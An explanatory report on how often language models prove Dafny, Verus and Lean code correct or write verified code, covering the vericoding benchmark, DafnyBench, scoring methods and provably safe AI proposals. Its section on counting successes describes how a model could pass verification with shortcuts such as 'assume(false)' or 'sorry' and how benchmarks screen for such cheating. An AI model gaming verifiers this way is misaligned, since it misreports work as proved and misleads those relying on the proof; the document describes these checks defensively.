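# How often language models prove code correct and write verified code in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and what the gap shows

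## Specifications, proofs and the two tasks

Formal verification means proving, in a form that a machine can check, that a program meets a precise statement of what it must do. The idea goes back to Alan Turing's time. Programmers apply it to only a tiny share of software because writing the proof usually takes far more work than writing the program. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, might do this work, and researchers have begun to measure how often they succeed.

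The measurements cover two main tasks: proving a finished program correct, and writing both a program and its proof when given only a statement of what the program must do. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, call the second task vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", where a model writes code from a loose description and nobody proves anything about it. In their tests, several models between them proved 96.8% of a set of existing Dafny programs correct, but they vericoded only 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

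### What a proof establishes that tests cannot

The task is to add two numbers, each given as a list of bits with the lowest bit first. The list [0, 1, 1] stands for 0·1 + 1·2 + 1·4 = 6, and [1, 1] stands for 3. The benchmark labels this task DB0000 in Dafny, VB0000 in Verus and LB0000 in Lean.

A specification is the formal statement of what the program must do. Here it has a precondition, which the caller must guarantee: both input lists contain only 0s and 1s. It also has a postcondition, which the program must guarantee in return: the output contains only 0s and 1s, and its value is the sum of the two input values. The value of a list has a short recursive definition:

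$$\mathrm{val}([\,]) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{val}(x :: xs) = x + 2\cdot\mathrm{val}(xs)$$

where $x :: xs$ is a list with first element $x$ and remainder $xs$. Nothing in the specification mentions carrying a 1 to the next place. How to add is the business of the implementation, the code that runs. The proof is the argument that this code meets the specification on every permitted input, and the verifier is the tool that accepts or rejects the code with its proof.

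A programmer without a verifier would test the code. Suppose the code drops the last carry. It then adds 1 and 2 correctly, and 4 and 3, but for 6 and 3 it returns [1, 0, 0], which stands for 1. A tester would probably catch this bug but could miss one that needs a rare input, because there are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of 64-bit lists and a test run can cover only a tiny fraction of them. A proof covers all of these pairs, and lists of every other length too.

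A proof covers the specification as written, which may fall short of what its writer intended. In an example from the Dafny tutorial, a method is supposed to compute the absolute value of a number, but its only postcondition is that the result is not negative, so a body that always returns 0 passes. Similarly, if the clause about the sum were deleted from the addition task, a program that always returns the empty list would count as "correct". A specification so weak that a useless program satisfies it is called vacuous.

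### Dafny: conditions for a solver

Dafny is a programming language with specifications built in. The addition task looks like this in it, slightly rewritten from the benchmark's version:

```
predicate Bits(list: seq<int>) {
  forall d :: d in list ==> d == 0 || d == 1
}
ghost function Val(list: seq<int>): int {
  if list == [] then 0 else list[0] + 2 * Val(list[1..])
}
method Add(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
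  requires Bits(a) && Bits(b)
  ensures  Bits(r) && Val(r) == Val(a) + Val(b)
{
  // blank
}
```

The keyword `requires` introduces a precondition, and `ensures` introduces a postcondition. `ghost` marks code used only for verification, which the compiler leaves out of the program that runs. The model fills in the blank and may add its own helper functions and lemmas (small theorems), but must leave everything else here unchanged. In the benchmark's file, the blank holds the line `assume false`, a placeholder that lets the unfinished file compile.

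Schoolbook addition is one way to fill it. The sketch below omits the definitions of a few small helpers. `First` gives the first bit of a list, or 0 if the list is empty, `Rest` gives the list without that bit, and `Pow2` gives powers of two.

```
  var x, y, c := a, b, 0;   // bits still to add, and the carry
  ghost var p := 1;         // place value of the next bit
  r := [];
  while x != [] || y != [] || c != 0
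    invariant Bits(x) && Bits(y) && Bits(r) && 0 <= c <= 1
    invariant p == Pow2(|r|)
    invariant Val(r) + p * (Val(x) + Val(y) + c) == Val(a) + Val(b)
    decreases |x| + |y| + c
  {
    var s := First(x) + First(y) + c;
    Append(r, s % 2);       // a lemma, see below
    r, c := r + [s % 2], s / 2;
    x, y := Rest(x), Rest(y);
    p := 2 * p;
  }
```

About half of these lines do the adding. The rest are proof hints, which are annotations that the verifier needs but the running program does not. The most important are the loop invariants. A loop may run any number of times, so a verifier cannot check it pass by pass for every possible input. Instead, the author supplies a statement that holds before the first pass and after every pass, and the verifier uses it in the proof. The main invariant, the third one above, states that the value of the bits already written, plus the value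 of everything still to add at its proper place, always equals the sum. For 6 + 3, it works out as follows.

| Passes done | r | x | y | c | p | Val(r) + p × (Val(x) + Val(y) + c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [] | [0,1,1] | [1,1] | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 × (6 + 3 + 0) = 9 |
| 1 | [1] | [1,1] | [1] | 0 | 2 | 1 + 2 × (3 + 1 + 0) = 9 |
| 2 | [1,0] | [1] | [] | 1 | 4 | 1 + 4 × (1 + 0 + 1) = 9 |
| 3 | [1,0,0] | [] | [] | 1 | 8 | 1 + 8 × (0 + 0 + 1) = 9 |
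| 4 | [1,0,0,1] | [] | [] | 0 | 16 | 9 + 16 × (0 + 0 + 0) = 9 |

To check the program, the tool translates it into logical formulas called verification conditions. According to the Dafny user's guide, it then checks these with Boogie, an intermediate verification system, and an SMT solver, typically Z3. An SMT solver is a program that decides logical formulas automatically. If $I$ stands for all the invariants together and $G$ for the condition that keeps the loop running, the main verification conditions are:

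1. The precondition implies $I$ at the moment the loop starts.
2. If $I$ and $G$ hold before a pass, then $I$ holds after it.
3. If $I$ holds and $G$ does not, the postcondition holds.

The `decreases` line also requires |x| + |y| + c to fall with every pass and never drop below zero, so the loop must end.

The third condition is easy. When the loop stops, both remaining lists are empty and the carry is 0, so the bracket vanishes and Val(r) equals the sum. The second is harder for a solver. `Val` takes a list apart from the front, while the loop adds new bits at the back, so the definition of `Val` does not directly give the value of the longer list. The missing fact is a lemma:

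```
lemma Append(r: seq<int>, d: int)
  ensures Val(r + [d]) == Val(r) + Pow2(|r|) * d
```

The lemma holds for lists of every length, and the proof is by induction. The base case is the empty list, and the inductive step shows that if the lemma holds for the tail of a list, it holds for the whole list. SMT solvers usually cannot carry out an induction unaided, so the author writes the lemma and the skeleton of its proof. In practice, Dafny might also need another assertion or two about the multiplication by p. An assertion is another kind of hint, a claim within the code that the verifier first proves and then uses.

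Leino (2017), who designed Dafny, explains in *Accessible Software Verification with Dafny* that the verifier is automatic but needs hints. The user declares ingredients such as invariants and termination measures, and the verifier fills in "the proof glue". This description fits the example well, though it makes finding the ingredients sound easier than it often is. An invariant must be strong enough to yield the postcondition but weak enough to hold on every pass of the loop.

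When Dafny rejects a program, the program may be wrong, or it may be right and the solver may lack a hint. This ambiguity matters for models that learn from error messages. According to the tutorial, the two cases can be difficult to tell apart.

### Verus, and what "Rust" means in these rates

Verus is a verifier for Rust, a widely used language for low-level software. It works much as Dafny does, with annotations in the source and Z3 to check them. The benchmark's "Rust" rate is for Rust with Verus annotations. Ordinary Rust files contain no preconditions, postconditions or invariants, so a model that writes excellent Rust may never have had to write any. Verus also doesn't accept all of Rust. *Verus* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, lists the features it handled at the time, including borrowing, generics and "simple traits".

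In Verus the head of the addition task reads roughly:

```
fn add(a: &Vec<i8>, b: &Vec<i8>) -> (r: Vec<i8>)
    requires bits(a@), bits(b@)
    ensures  bits(r@), val(r@) == val(a@) + val(b@)
```

In Verus, `@` turns a vector in memory into a mathematical sequence that proofs can reason about. The Verus guide describes three modes that separate executable code from reasoning about it: `spec` code describes properties, `proof` code proves them, and `exec` code runs. The compiler removes `spec` and `proof` code, which are called ghost code.

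The loop from the Dafny solution carries over to Verus, with two complications. First, elements of type `i8` are 8-bit machine integers, which hold values from −128 to 127, and Verus requires a proof that every executable sum stays in that range. The sum of two bits and a carry is at most 3, so this is easy to prove if the invariants state that every element is a bit. (In the guide, a function that multiplies an `i8` by 8 fails without the precondition that the input lies between −16 and 15.) Second, Verus allows unbounded integers only in ghost code, whereas Dafny's `int` can hold a number of any size at run time. On a long list, the place value p exceeds the range of every machine type, so in Verus it must be a ghost variable, as it is in the sketch above.

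A solver could unfold a recursive definition like that of `val` forever, so Verus allows one unfolding by default and lets the author ask for more. In the guide's example, Verus rejects the claim that the tenth triangular number is 55 until the author raises the limit to 11. Even a simple claim like val([0,1,1]) = 6 should run into the same limit.

### Lean: an explicit proof and a small kernel

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, best known for its use in mathematics. Its addition task has the program and the proof in separate places:

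```
def add (a b : List Int) : List Int := sorry

theorem add_ok (a b : List Int) (ha : Bits a) (hb : Bits b) :
    Bits (add a b) ∧ val (add a b) = val a + val b := by sorry
```

The word `sorry` marks a blank. The model fills the first blank with the program and the second with the proof that the program meets the specification. It may again add helpers.

A Lean proof is usually a script of tactics, which are commands such as "do induction on this list" or "simplify with these facts". Running the script produces a complete formal proof, which Lean's kernel checks step by step. The book *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions of Lean's logic. A faulty tactic does little harm, because the kernel rejects a bad proof whatever produced it. Dafny and Verus ordinarily have no comparable final check, so their users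 trust the translation into formulas and the solver's answer. In Lean, however, the author, or the tactics the author picks, must supply steps that Z3 would often find automatically. Some tactics automate much of this work, but the author still has to know which ones to use and when.

For the addition task a natural solution is a recursive function `addC` that takes the two lists and a carry c, together with a theorem that

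$$\mathrm{val}(\mathrm{addC}(a, b, c)) = \mathrm{val}(a) + \mathrm{val}(b) + c$$

whenever a and b are lists of bits and c is 0 or 1. The proof goes by induction on the lists, with a case for each way in which one or both may be empty, and every case comes down to a little arithmetic.

LB0000 also has an easier solution, which is to convert both lists to numbers, add them and convert the result back. This works because the function that gives the value of a list is ordinary executable code in the Lean file. In the Dafny and Verus files, the same function is ghost code, which the running program cannot call. Bursuc and colleagues used ghost functions partly to keep specifications from leaking an implementation.

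### Three tasks on the same example

The addition problem can serve for the two tasks already described and for a third, which starts further back.

| Task | The model receives | The model must write |
|---|---|---|
| Proving existing code | specification and implementation | the missing proof |
| Vericoding | specification | implementation and proof |
| End-to-end generation | a description in ordinary language | specification, implementation and proof |

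To prove existing code, the model would get the Dafny method with its loop but without the invariants, the `decreases` line, the ghost variable and the lemma. It would have to work out what stays true while this loop runs. DafnyBench, the collection of 782 Dafny programs that is the source of the 96.8% figure, contains problems of this kind. Bursuc and colleagues call the task "verification".

For vericoding, the model receives the method with an empty body and need not write a loop. A recursive version that puts each new bit at the front of the result needs neither the invariant nor the `Append` lemma, because `Val` also breaks lists down from the front. The recursive call's postcondition provides the fact that the invariant provided in the loop. The model therefore has more to write, but its choice of implementation determines what it has to prove.

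End-to-end generation begins with a plain-language request such as "write a function that adds two numbers given as bit strings". Bursuc and colleagues print a similar description of this task that does not indicate which end of the list holds the lowest bit. In an end-to-end task, the model would have to decide this itself, and if it chose wrongly, a flawless proof would certify the wrong program. CLEVER and VERINA, two collections of Lean problems, require a specification as well as code and a proof. Bursuc and colleagues turned their problems into vericoding tasks by removing the requirement to write a specification.

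The literature uses these terms more loosely than the table does. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 77 textbook algorithms in the same three languages, always supplies a description in ordinary language alongside the formal specification. This report still counts that as vericoding because the specification is fixed before the model starts.

### Counting a success

Bursuc and colleagues test every model the same way. The model receives the file with its blanks and returns text for each blank. A script searches this text for forbidden shortcuts and inserts it into the file, and then the verifier runs. The task counts as solved if the script finds no shortcuts and the verifier accepts the file. Otherwise, the model receives the error messages and its failed attempt and tries again. Each further try is called a repair round.

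For most vericoding tasks, each model had five attempts, made up of a first try and four repair rounds. For the family of big-number problems that includes the addition task, it had nine repair rounds. The limit for proving existing code was ten attempts. The attempts on a vericoding task were not independent, since each repair started from the previous failure. Bursuc and colleagues ran no trials with a fresh start, and they note that a model might get locked into a bad approach. Other studies set different limits, and a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts were allowed. Zhao and colleagues allowed most of their models 15 repair rounds, and gave the open-weight ones (models whose parameters anyone can download) up to ten separate runs of that length.

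The search for shortcuts is necessary because every verifier here has a way to accept code without a real proof. In Verus, `assume(false)` tells the solver to accept a contradiction as fact, after which it will confirm that 2 + 2 = 5. Lean's `sorry` rests on an axiom that can prove anything. People use these shortcuts as placeholders in unfinished proofs. The benchmark also fills its blanks with them, so without the ban a model could return a Dafny or Verus file unchanged and pass. The instructions for Dafny and Verus forbid the shortcuts outright. Those for Lean let the model leave a `sorry` in an early round to get useful error messages, as long as none remains at the end. The models also could not rewrite the specification, for instance by weakening a postcondition to `ensures true`, because they could edit only the blanks.

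Lean users can also run `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on and so reveals a `sorry` even in a lemma the theorem uses only indirectly. The Lean language reference recommends stricter checks for proofs that might have been written to deceive, including AI-generated proofs that no one has reviewed.

Once each task has a verdict, there are two common ways to turn verdicts into a rate. If $S_m$ is the set of tasks that model $m$ solved and $N$ is the number of tasks, then

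$$\text{rate of } m = \frac{|S_m|}{N}, \qquad \text{model union} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_m S_m\right|}{N}.$$

The model union counts a task as solved if at least one model solved it. If one model solves the first six of ten tasks and another solves the fourth to the eighth, the best single model scores 60% and the union 80%. The union is never lower than the best single rate, and it tends to grow as more models are included. All four percentages at the start of this section are unions. The vericoding union covers nine models, so a typical task was attempted up to 45 times.

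A user could obtain the union rate by running all nine models and keeping whichever program passes the verifier's automatic check. This would cost several times as much as running a single model. Such a figure would be close to meaningless for essays or legal advice, where somebody would still have to find the one good answer among nine.

Zhao and colleagues report how many solutions the verifier accepts and, as a stricter count, how many of those remain after another language model removes any that cheat or implement a different algorithm from the one requested. The verifier would accept a Lean solution to the addition task that converts both lists to numbers, adds them and converts the sum back to a list, but the language model should reject it if the task had required bit-by-bit addition with a carry.

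## The September 2025 figures and how they were obtained

Thirteen researchers at the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built the benchmark behind the three vericoding rates. The rates come from the preprint that Bursuc and colleagues posted on 26 September 2025. They published the work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 with Ionel Emilian Chiosa as first author, so the benchmark may also be cited under his name.

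Bursuc and colleagues mainly wanted a larger benchmark. The two earlier vericoding collections they list for these languages, CLEVER and VERINA, contain 161 and 189 tasks. The new benchmark has 12,504 specifications, with 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. The team gave models only the 10,868 specifications that passed its checks.

### Where the tasks came from

Few people write formal specifications, so the team used language models to turn material from existing collections into tasks in all three languages. The table lists the tasks that passed the checks.

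| Source | Original material | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | Python programming problems | 677 | 536 | 676 |
| NumpyTriple | documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work | 603 | 581 | 603 |
| DafnyBench | verified Dafny programs | 443 | 440 | 440 |
| VerifiedCogen | Rust programs with Verus specifications | 172 | 172 | 172 |
| HumanEval, or CLEVER in Lean | short Python exercises | 162 | 161 | 161 |
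| VERINA | Lean problems | 157 | 156 | 189 |
| BigNum | arithmetic on big numbers, written in Dafny for this benchmark | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| NumpySimple | NumPy documentation, in a simpler format | 58 | 58 | 59 |
| FVAPPS | Python problems with specifications in Lean | – | – | 4,006 |
| Total | | 2,334 | 2,166 | 6,368 |

If a source already had formal specifications, the team replaced the implementations and proofs with blanks. Sources with only Python code or documentation first needed formal specifications, which were mostly written by a language model.

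A language model translated each specification into the target language, the tools for that language checked the result, and any errors went back to the model for another try. A language model then compared the translation with the original to check for lost conditions, such as a complicated postcondition that had become `ensures true`. The team also read a random sample by hand and found a handful of specifications that a trivial program would satisfy.

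The Verus tasks depend most on this process. Only the 172 VerifiedCogen tasks were originally in Verus. The other 1,994 are new in that language, and most of them are machine translations. An automatic scan flagged 150 of the 440 Verus tasks from DafnyBench for problems with ghost types.

Many tasks also resemble one another. The scan marked 42% of the Dafny tasks from DafnyBench as near-duplicates, but fewer than 1% of those from APPS. In one pair of near-duplicates, both tasks are to count the multiples of a given number within a range, with slightly different preconditions. The share is 98% for BigNum because the team deliberately made 62 tasks from the 13 functions it wrote, varying which helper functions the model receives. A model that can solve one near-duplicate can probably solve several, so the rates rest on fewer independent tests than there are tasks.

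### Running nine models

The team tested nine off-the-shelf models from six developers without extra training. It informally tried a few variations of the instructions but did not optimise them.

Bursuc and colleagues released the outcomes of 55,397 runs, where a run is one model's full set of attempts at one task. Nine models and 10,868 tasks would make 97,812 runs, so the released file cannot cover every pairing. The team spent about $25,000 on access to the models, which is at most about 45 cents per released run. The vericoding attempts on the 172 VerifiedCogen tasks in Lean used 2.6 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or roughly 15,000 per task. These budgets are small by the standards of automated theorem proving, and the rates measure what the models could do with little help.

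### The rates in each language

Bursuc and colleagues report Lean's FVAPPS tasks separately, so the main Lean rate covers 2,361 tasks.

| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean | Lean, FVAPPS only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | **67.5%** | 24.6% | 10.7% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.9% | 16.5% | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 | 66.1% | **30.9%** | **17.9%** | **38.0%** |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.6% | 19.9% | 11.9% | 4.0% |
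| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 24.1% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Grok Code | 53.0% | 15.5% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | 42.0% | 16.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.2% | 9.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3.1 | 36.2% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Model union | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% | 41.8% |

The best single model in each language solved 67.5% of the tasks in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean. Combining all the models' results increases the number of solved tasks by about a fifth in Dafny and by half in Lean. This can help when models fail on different tasks, and it matters more in Lean because even the best model fails so often.

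A model's performance in one language did not reliably predict its performance in another. The top four models in Dafny scored within three points of each other. GPT-5 mini was one of them, slightly ahead of the larger GPT-5, but in Lean it solved only a third as many tasks as GPT-5.

The team kept FVAPPS separate because its specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions. FVAPPS has unit tests that might have caught some of these, but the team did not apply them in this experiment. Because FVAPPS has 4,006 tasks, more than all the other Lean sources combined, including it would raise the Lean union from 27% to about 36%. GPT-5 solved nearly all of the FVAPPS tasks that any model solved, and no other model's success rate there reached 13%.

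These rates are for 2025 models given five attempts per task. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) repeated the method on 423 of the Lean tasks with newer models. Without reasoning, closed models from US companies did about as well as before. But GPT-5.4, working as a proof agent with search tools and up to 50 calls per task, solved 95.0% of the tasks. The 27% rate for Lean therefore understates what models could do by May 2026.

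### How much the source matters

Within each language, the rate varies widely with the source of the tasks. These are the model unions:

| Source | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerifiedCogen | 95.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| HumanEval, or CLEVER in Lean | 93.2% | 26.1% | 8.1% |
| VERINA | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |
| APPS | 83.0% | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| NumpyTriple | 77.9% | 55.8% | 7.6% |
| NumpySimple | 75.9% | 37.9% | 52.5% |
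| DafnyBench | 71.9% | 34.8% | 34.1% |
| BigNum | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |

Dafny comes first in every row, but the order of Verus and Lean varies. Lean is ahead on NumpySimple and BigNum, and the two are nearly level on APPS and DafnyBench. Much of Verus's overall lead comes from NumpyTriple, which supplies about a quarter of the tasks in each language. Its Lean tasks use Hoare triples, statements that combine a precondition, a program and a postcondition, and rely on a Lean feature called `mvcgen`. Bursuc and colleagues think the models did badly on these tasks because `mvcgen` is new. Without NumpyTriple, the Verus union would be about 40% and the Lean union about 33%, reducing the difference from 17.5 points to about 7.

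The rows also don't always compare translations of the same problem. In the HumanEval row, a language model produced the Dafny specifications from Python, while the Lean specifications are CLEVER's own. Some of the drop from 93% to 8% may therefore come from the specifications rather than the language.

Weighted by number of tasks, the results in the Dafny column average 80.4%, not the published 82.2%. The same calculation reproduces the published Verus and Lean totals. The error may be in the 71.9% for DafnyBench, since a value of about 81% would give the published Dafny total. The two-point difference hardly affects the overall picture, but it is a reason not to rely on the DafnyBench figure.

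### Long solutions and extra descriptions

Bursuc and colleagues also looked at what makes a task hard. Specification length was the weakest predictor of success. A short statement can be hard to prove, as Fermat's Last Theorem shows. The length of the model's solution showed a clearer trend, with longer solutions failing more often. The ratio of code length to specification length fell in between.

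Length may not be the cause of failure, because hard tasks tend to need longer solutions and a file may also grow while a model patches it through four repair rounds. These results all concern small programs, with solutions typically under 100 lines.

Another experiment, on the VERINA problems in Dafny and Verus, tested whether models do better when they also see a description of the task in ordinary language. The descriptions did not significantly improve results, which were slightly worse on average. In Dafny, GPT-5's success rate fell from 76.4% to 68.8%, and the union (the share of problems solved by at least one model) fell from 87.3% to 86.6%. In Verus, the union fell from 46.8% to 37.8%. Across both languages, five of the eighteen model results rose, eleven fell and two stayed the same.

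Each problem is worth about 0.6 points, so GPT-5's drop in Dafny amounts to about 12 problems. Some of that could be chance, so the drop is weak evidence that descriptions do harm. But the lack of a benefit fits the team's observation that models write implementations easily and struggle with proofs. A description may help a model understand what the program should do, but it doesn't supply loop invariants. It could also lower the score where a specification is too weak, because a model that follows the description may attempt a harder proof than it needs to pass. In a hand check of successful solutions, the team judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated.

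### DafnyBench, the test of proving existing code

In *DafnyBench*, Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues (2024) collected the 782 programs behind the 96.8% figure, all of which already had complete proofs. The team took 556 of them from GitHub. They downloaded all the Dafny files there from before the end of 2023 (about 15,000), removed duplicates, and kept files that passed the verifier and contained both postconditions and proof hints. The other 226 programs came from two smaller collections, one of textbook programs and one of Python exercises translated into Dafny.

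To make a task, the team deleted every `assert` and `invariant` statement from the program body. The model had to return the whole program with working replacements, without markers showing where the deleted statements had been. It passed if Dafny accepted the program, the preconditions and postconditions were intact, and the model had not switched off verification. It had up to ten attempts and saw Dafny's error messages after each failure.

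This leaves more of the proof in place than the phrase "proving existing code" suggests. DafnyBench would remove the three invariants from the addition program in the previous section. It would leave the `decreases` line, the ghost variable `p`, the `Append` lemma and the call to that lemma, which together contain much of the proof's idea. On average, the hints make up about 260 of a program's 1,900 characters.

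Dafny verified 26.9% of the stripped programs with no hints added, which is the baseline for the models' scores. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus did best with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4 Turbo with 59.8% and GPT-4o with 59.3%. CodeLlama, a small open-weight model, reached 28.0%, only 1.1 points above the baseline. Success rates fell as programs grew longer and as more hint text was missing.

Bursuc and colleagues ran the benchmark again in 2025 with the same instructions and number of attempts. They tested seven of their nine models, but ran four of those seven on only part of the 782 programs.

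| Model | Programs tried | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 782 | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 782 | 85.2% |
| Grok Code | 782 | 82.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 278 | 81.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 437 | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3.1 | 621 | 73.8% |
| GPT-5 | 768 | 72.0% |
| Model union | 782 | 96.8% |

GPT-5 ranked low partly because of the set-up. The team capped the length of each reply and counted a reply that kept hitting the cap as a failed attempt. They give this as the reason for GPT-5's lower score.

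In their abstract, Bursuc and colleagues say that the success rate on this benchmark rose from 68% to 96% in a year. The 68% is for Claude 3 Opus alone, while the 96% counts every program solved by at least one of seven models. The best single model solved 68% in 2024 and 89% in 2025, which is still a large improvement, since the share of unsolved programs fell from 32% to 11%.

Two things might have inflated the 2025 result a little. The 2025 models could write replies twice as long as the earlier models could. They may also have seen some of the programs, including their hints, during training, because most of the benchmark had been public on GitHub. Loughridge and colleagues raised this second concern themselves.

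*AxDafny* (2026) reports success on 725 of the 782 programs, or 92.7%, with a single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It gives the best earlier result as 86.2%, although Claude Opus 4.1 had already reached 89.2% in the 2025 rerun. AxDafny's result is still four points below the seven-model union.

### The size of the gap

The difference between proving existing code and vericoding in Dafny depends on which rates one subtracts.

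| Comparison | Proving | Vericoding | Gap | Unsolved: proving / vericoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union against union | 96.8% | 82.2% | 14.6 points | 3.2% / 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 on all tasks | 89.2% | 67.5% | 21.7 points | 10.8% / 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, vericoding tasks from DafnyBench only | 89.2% | 67.0% | 22.2 points | 10.8% / 33.0% |

When the models' results are pooled, the gap between proving and vericoding is smallest in percentage points but largest as a ratio of failure rates. The share of tasks left unsolved was between five and six times as large in vericoding as in proving for the pooled models, and three times as large for Opus 4.1 alone. Neither measure is more correct, and they differ because a few percentage points near 100% make a large proportional difference to the number of failures.

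For most purposes, the Opus 4.1 comparisons are cleaner than the unions, which cover seven models for proving and nine for vericoding. Restricting the vericoding tasks to those from DafnyBench also removes most of the difference in subject matter, but the problems are still not identical. Bursuc and colleagues split the larger programs into tasks with one method each and dropped files that had no method, which produced 929 tasks, of which 443 passed the checks. The proving test kept all 782 programs whole.

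The corresponding union comparison, 96.8% against 71.9%, would give a gap of 25 points, but it relies on the one cell in the Dafny results that seems wrong.

The number of attempts also differed: ten for proving, but five for most vericoding tasks. The effect is hard to estimate because the team published no success rates by attempt for the 2025 models. In 2024, Loughridge and colleagues found that the best models solved about 54% of the programs at the first attempt and levelled off near 65% by the fifth. Claude 3 Opus reached 67.8% after ten. If Opus 4.1 gained as little from its last five attempts, those attempts explain perhaps three of the 22 points. Newer models may make better use of error messages, which would make that share larger.

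The programs that verify without hints widen the gap as well. A model can score on these by returning the file as it received it, and the vericoding tasks have no comparable group, since a file with its blanks unfilled fails. If Opus 4.1 solved all of the easy 26.9%, its rate on the programs that did need hints was

$$\frac{89.2 - 26.9}{100 - 26.9} \approx 85\%.$$

The gap between that rate and the 67.0% for vericoding is about 18 points. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain a gap this large, because with 443 tasks the standard error of the vericoding rate is a little over two points, or somewhat more allowing for the near-duplicates.

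## Four views of what the figures mean for verified AI

"Verified AI" can mean AI-written software with a machine-checked proof, which is what vericoding produces. It can also mean an AI system with a proof that its own behaviour is safe, such as a chatbot proved never to help anyone build a weapon. The success rates in Dafny, Verus and Lean measure progress towards verified software. They are relevant to the safety of AI systems themselves only if verified software can be used to make those systems safe, and two groups of researchers have proposed a way to do this.

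### From a trained network to a proved program

A neural network is a short program that repeats a few arithmetic operations over billions of learned numbers. Its abilities come from those numbers, which nobody wrote or knows how to annotate with loop invariants. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes the inner workings of language models as "far too messy to lend themselves to easy formal verification".

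They therefore want to leave the network out of the finished product, a suggestion they themselves call controversial. The network learns a skill, and ordinary code then takes over the work. This code would be proof-carrying code, meaning software that can produce a proof that it meets its specification. They see four steps:

1. Discover the algorithm and the knowledge that the task requires.
2. Write the specification.
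3. Write code that meets it.
4. Prove that the code meets it.

Machine learning already beats people at the first step for many tasks. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the second step, with help from AI, and they consider the last two steps the hard ones.

They expect little loss of performance from the switch. In their account, networks are powerful because they are differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small change to each number in the network would affect the error. Training can therefore improve the network step by step instead of searching through all possible programs. Once training is over, the network no longer needs to be differentiable. The argument assumes that the network contains an algorithm compact enough to write down, which is plausible for arithmetic, but the equivalent code for recognising sarcasm might be as large and opaque as the network.

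A language model could write the code directly, or a second AI system could extract the algorithm from the trained network using methods from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example of extraction. A network had learned to add, an automated tool turned what it had learned into Python code, and his team then used Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set.

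Tegmark and Omohundro also want hardware that runs code only if it comes with a proof, and they call this programme the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks). They base this claim on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. But the theorem does not guarantee a proof short enough for anyone to find, so a system could be safe even if nobody can prove it.

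*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, places this idea in a wider framework. A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification within that model. The network can stay in place if the verifier checks its outputs before they take effect. A complementary approach is to replace networks with verifiable software, in whole systems or in key modules.

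Ordinary programs fit this framework easily. In the paper's example of translating code from C to Rust, the world model consists of the program's preconditions and a description of what an attacker can do. In the addition task from the vericoding benchmark, the precondition is the whole world model, the postcondition is the specification, and Dafny is the verifier. The benchmark supplies the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss a household robot and a medical adviser, for which someone would first have to write a model of a home or a human body.

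The two plans draw on different tasks at different points:

| Part of the plan | Available at the start | What the AI must do |
|---|---|---|
| Verify an algorithm extracted from a network | code, plus a specification that people supply | prove existing code |
| Have a language model write the replacement | specification | vericode |
| Translate C into Rust | the C program, which serves as the specification | vericode, with equivalence to the C program as the goal |
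| Replace faulty old software | old code whose intended purpose is uncertain | infer the specification, then vericode |
| Build operating systems that run only proved code | specification | vericode on a large scale |

Vericoding appears in the plans more often than proving existing code does, because existing code can be proved correct only if it already meets its specification. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to rebuild old software because it contains so many bugs, and an algorithm extracted from a network might also fail on rare inputs. Tegmark and Omohundro add that it is often better to create code and proof together than to write the code first. The plans therefore depend more on the vericoding rates than on the higher rate for proving existing code.

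Tegmark co-authored the vericoding benchmark, and he and Omohundro had already listed large verification benchmarks in their paper as a problem for others to work on. The benchmark therefore came partly from people who already hoped for high success rates, although anyone can check the released tasks and results.

### Proof as a routine step

Bursuc and colleagues expect AI to cut the cost of bug-free software dramatically. They imagine verification as "simply a built-in final step of future compilers", which would find faults in code and try to fix them. People might then write only specifications.

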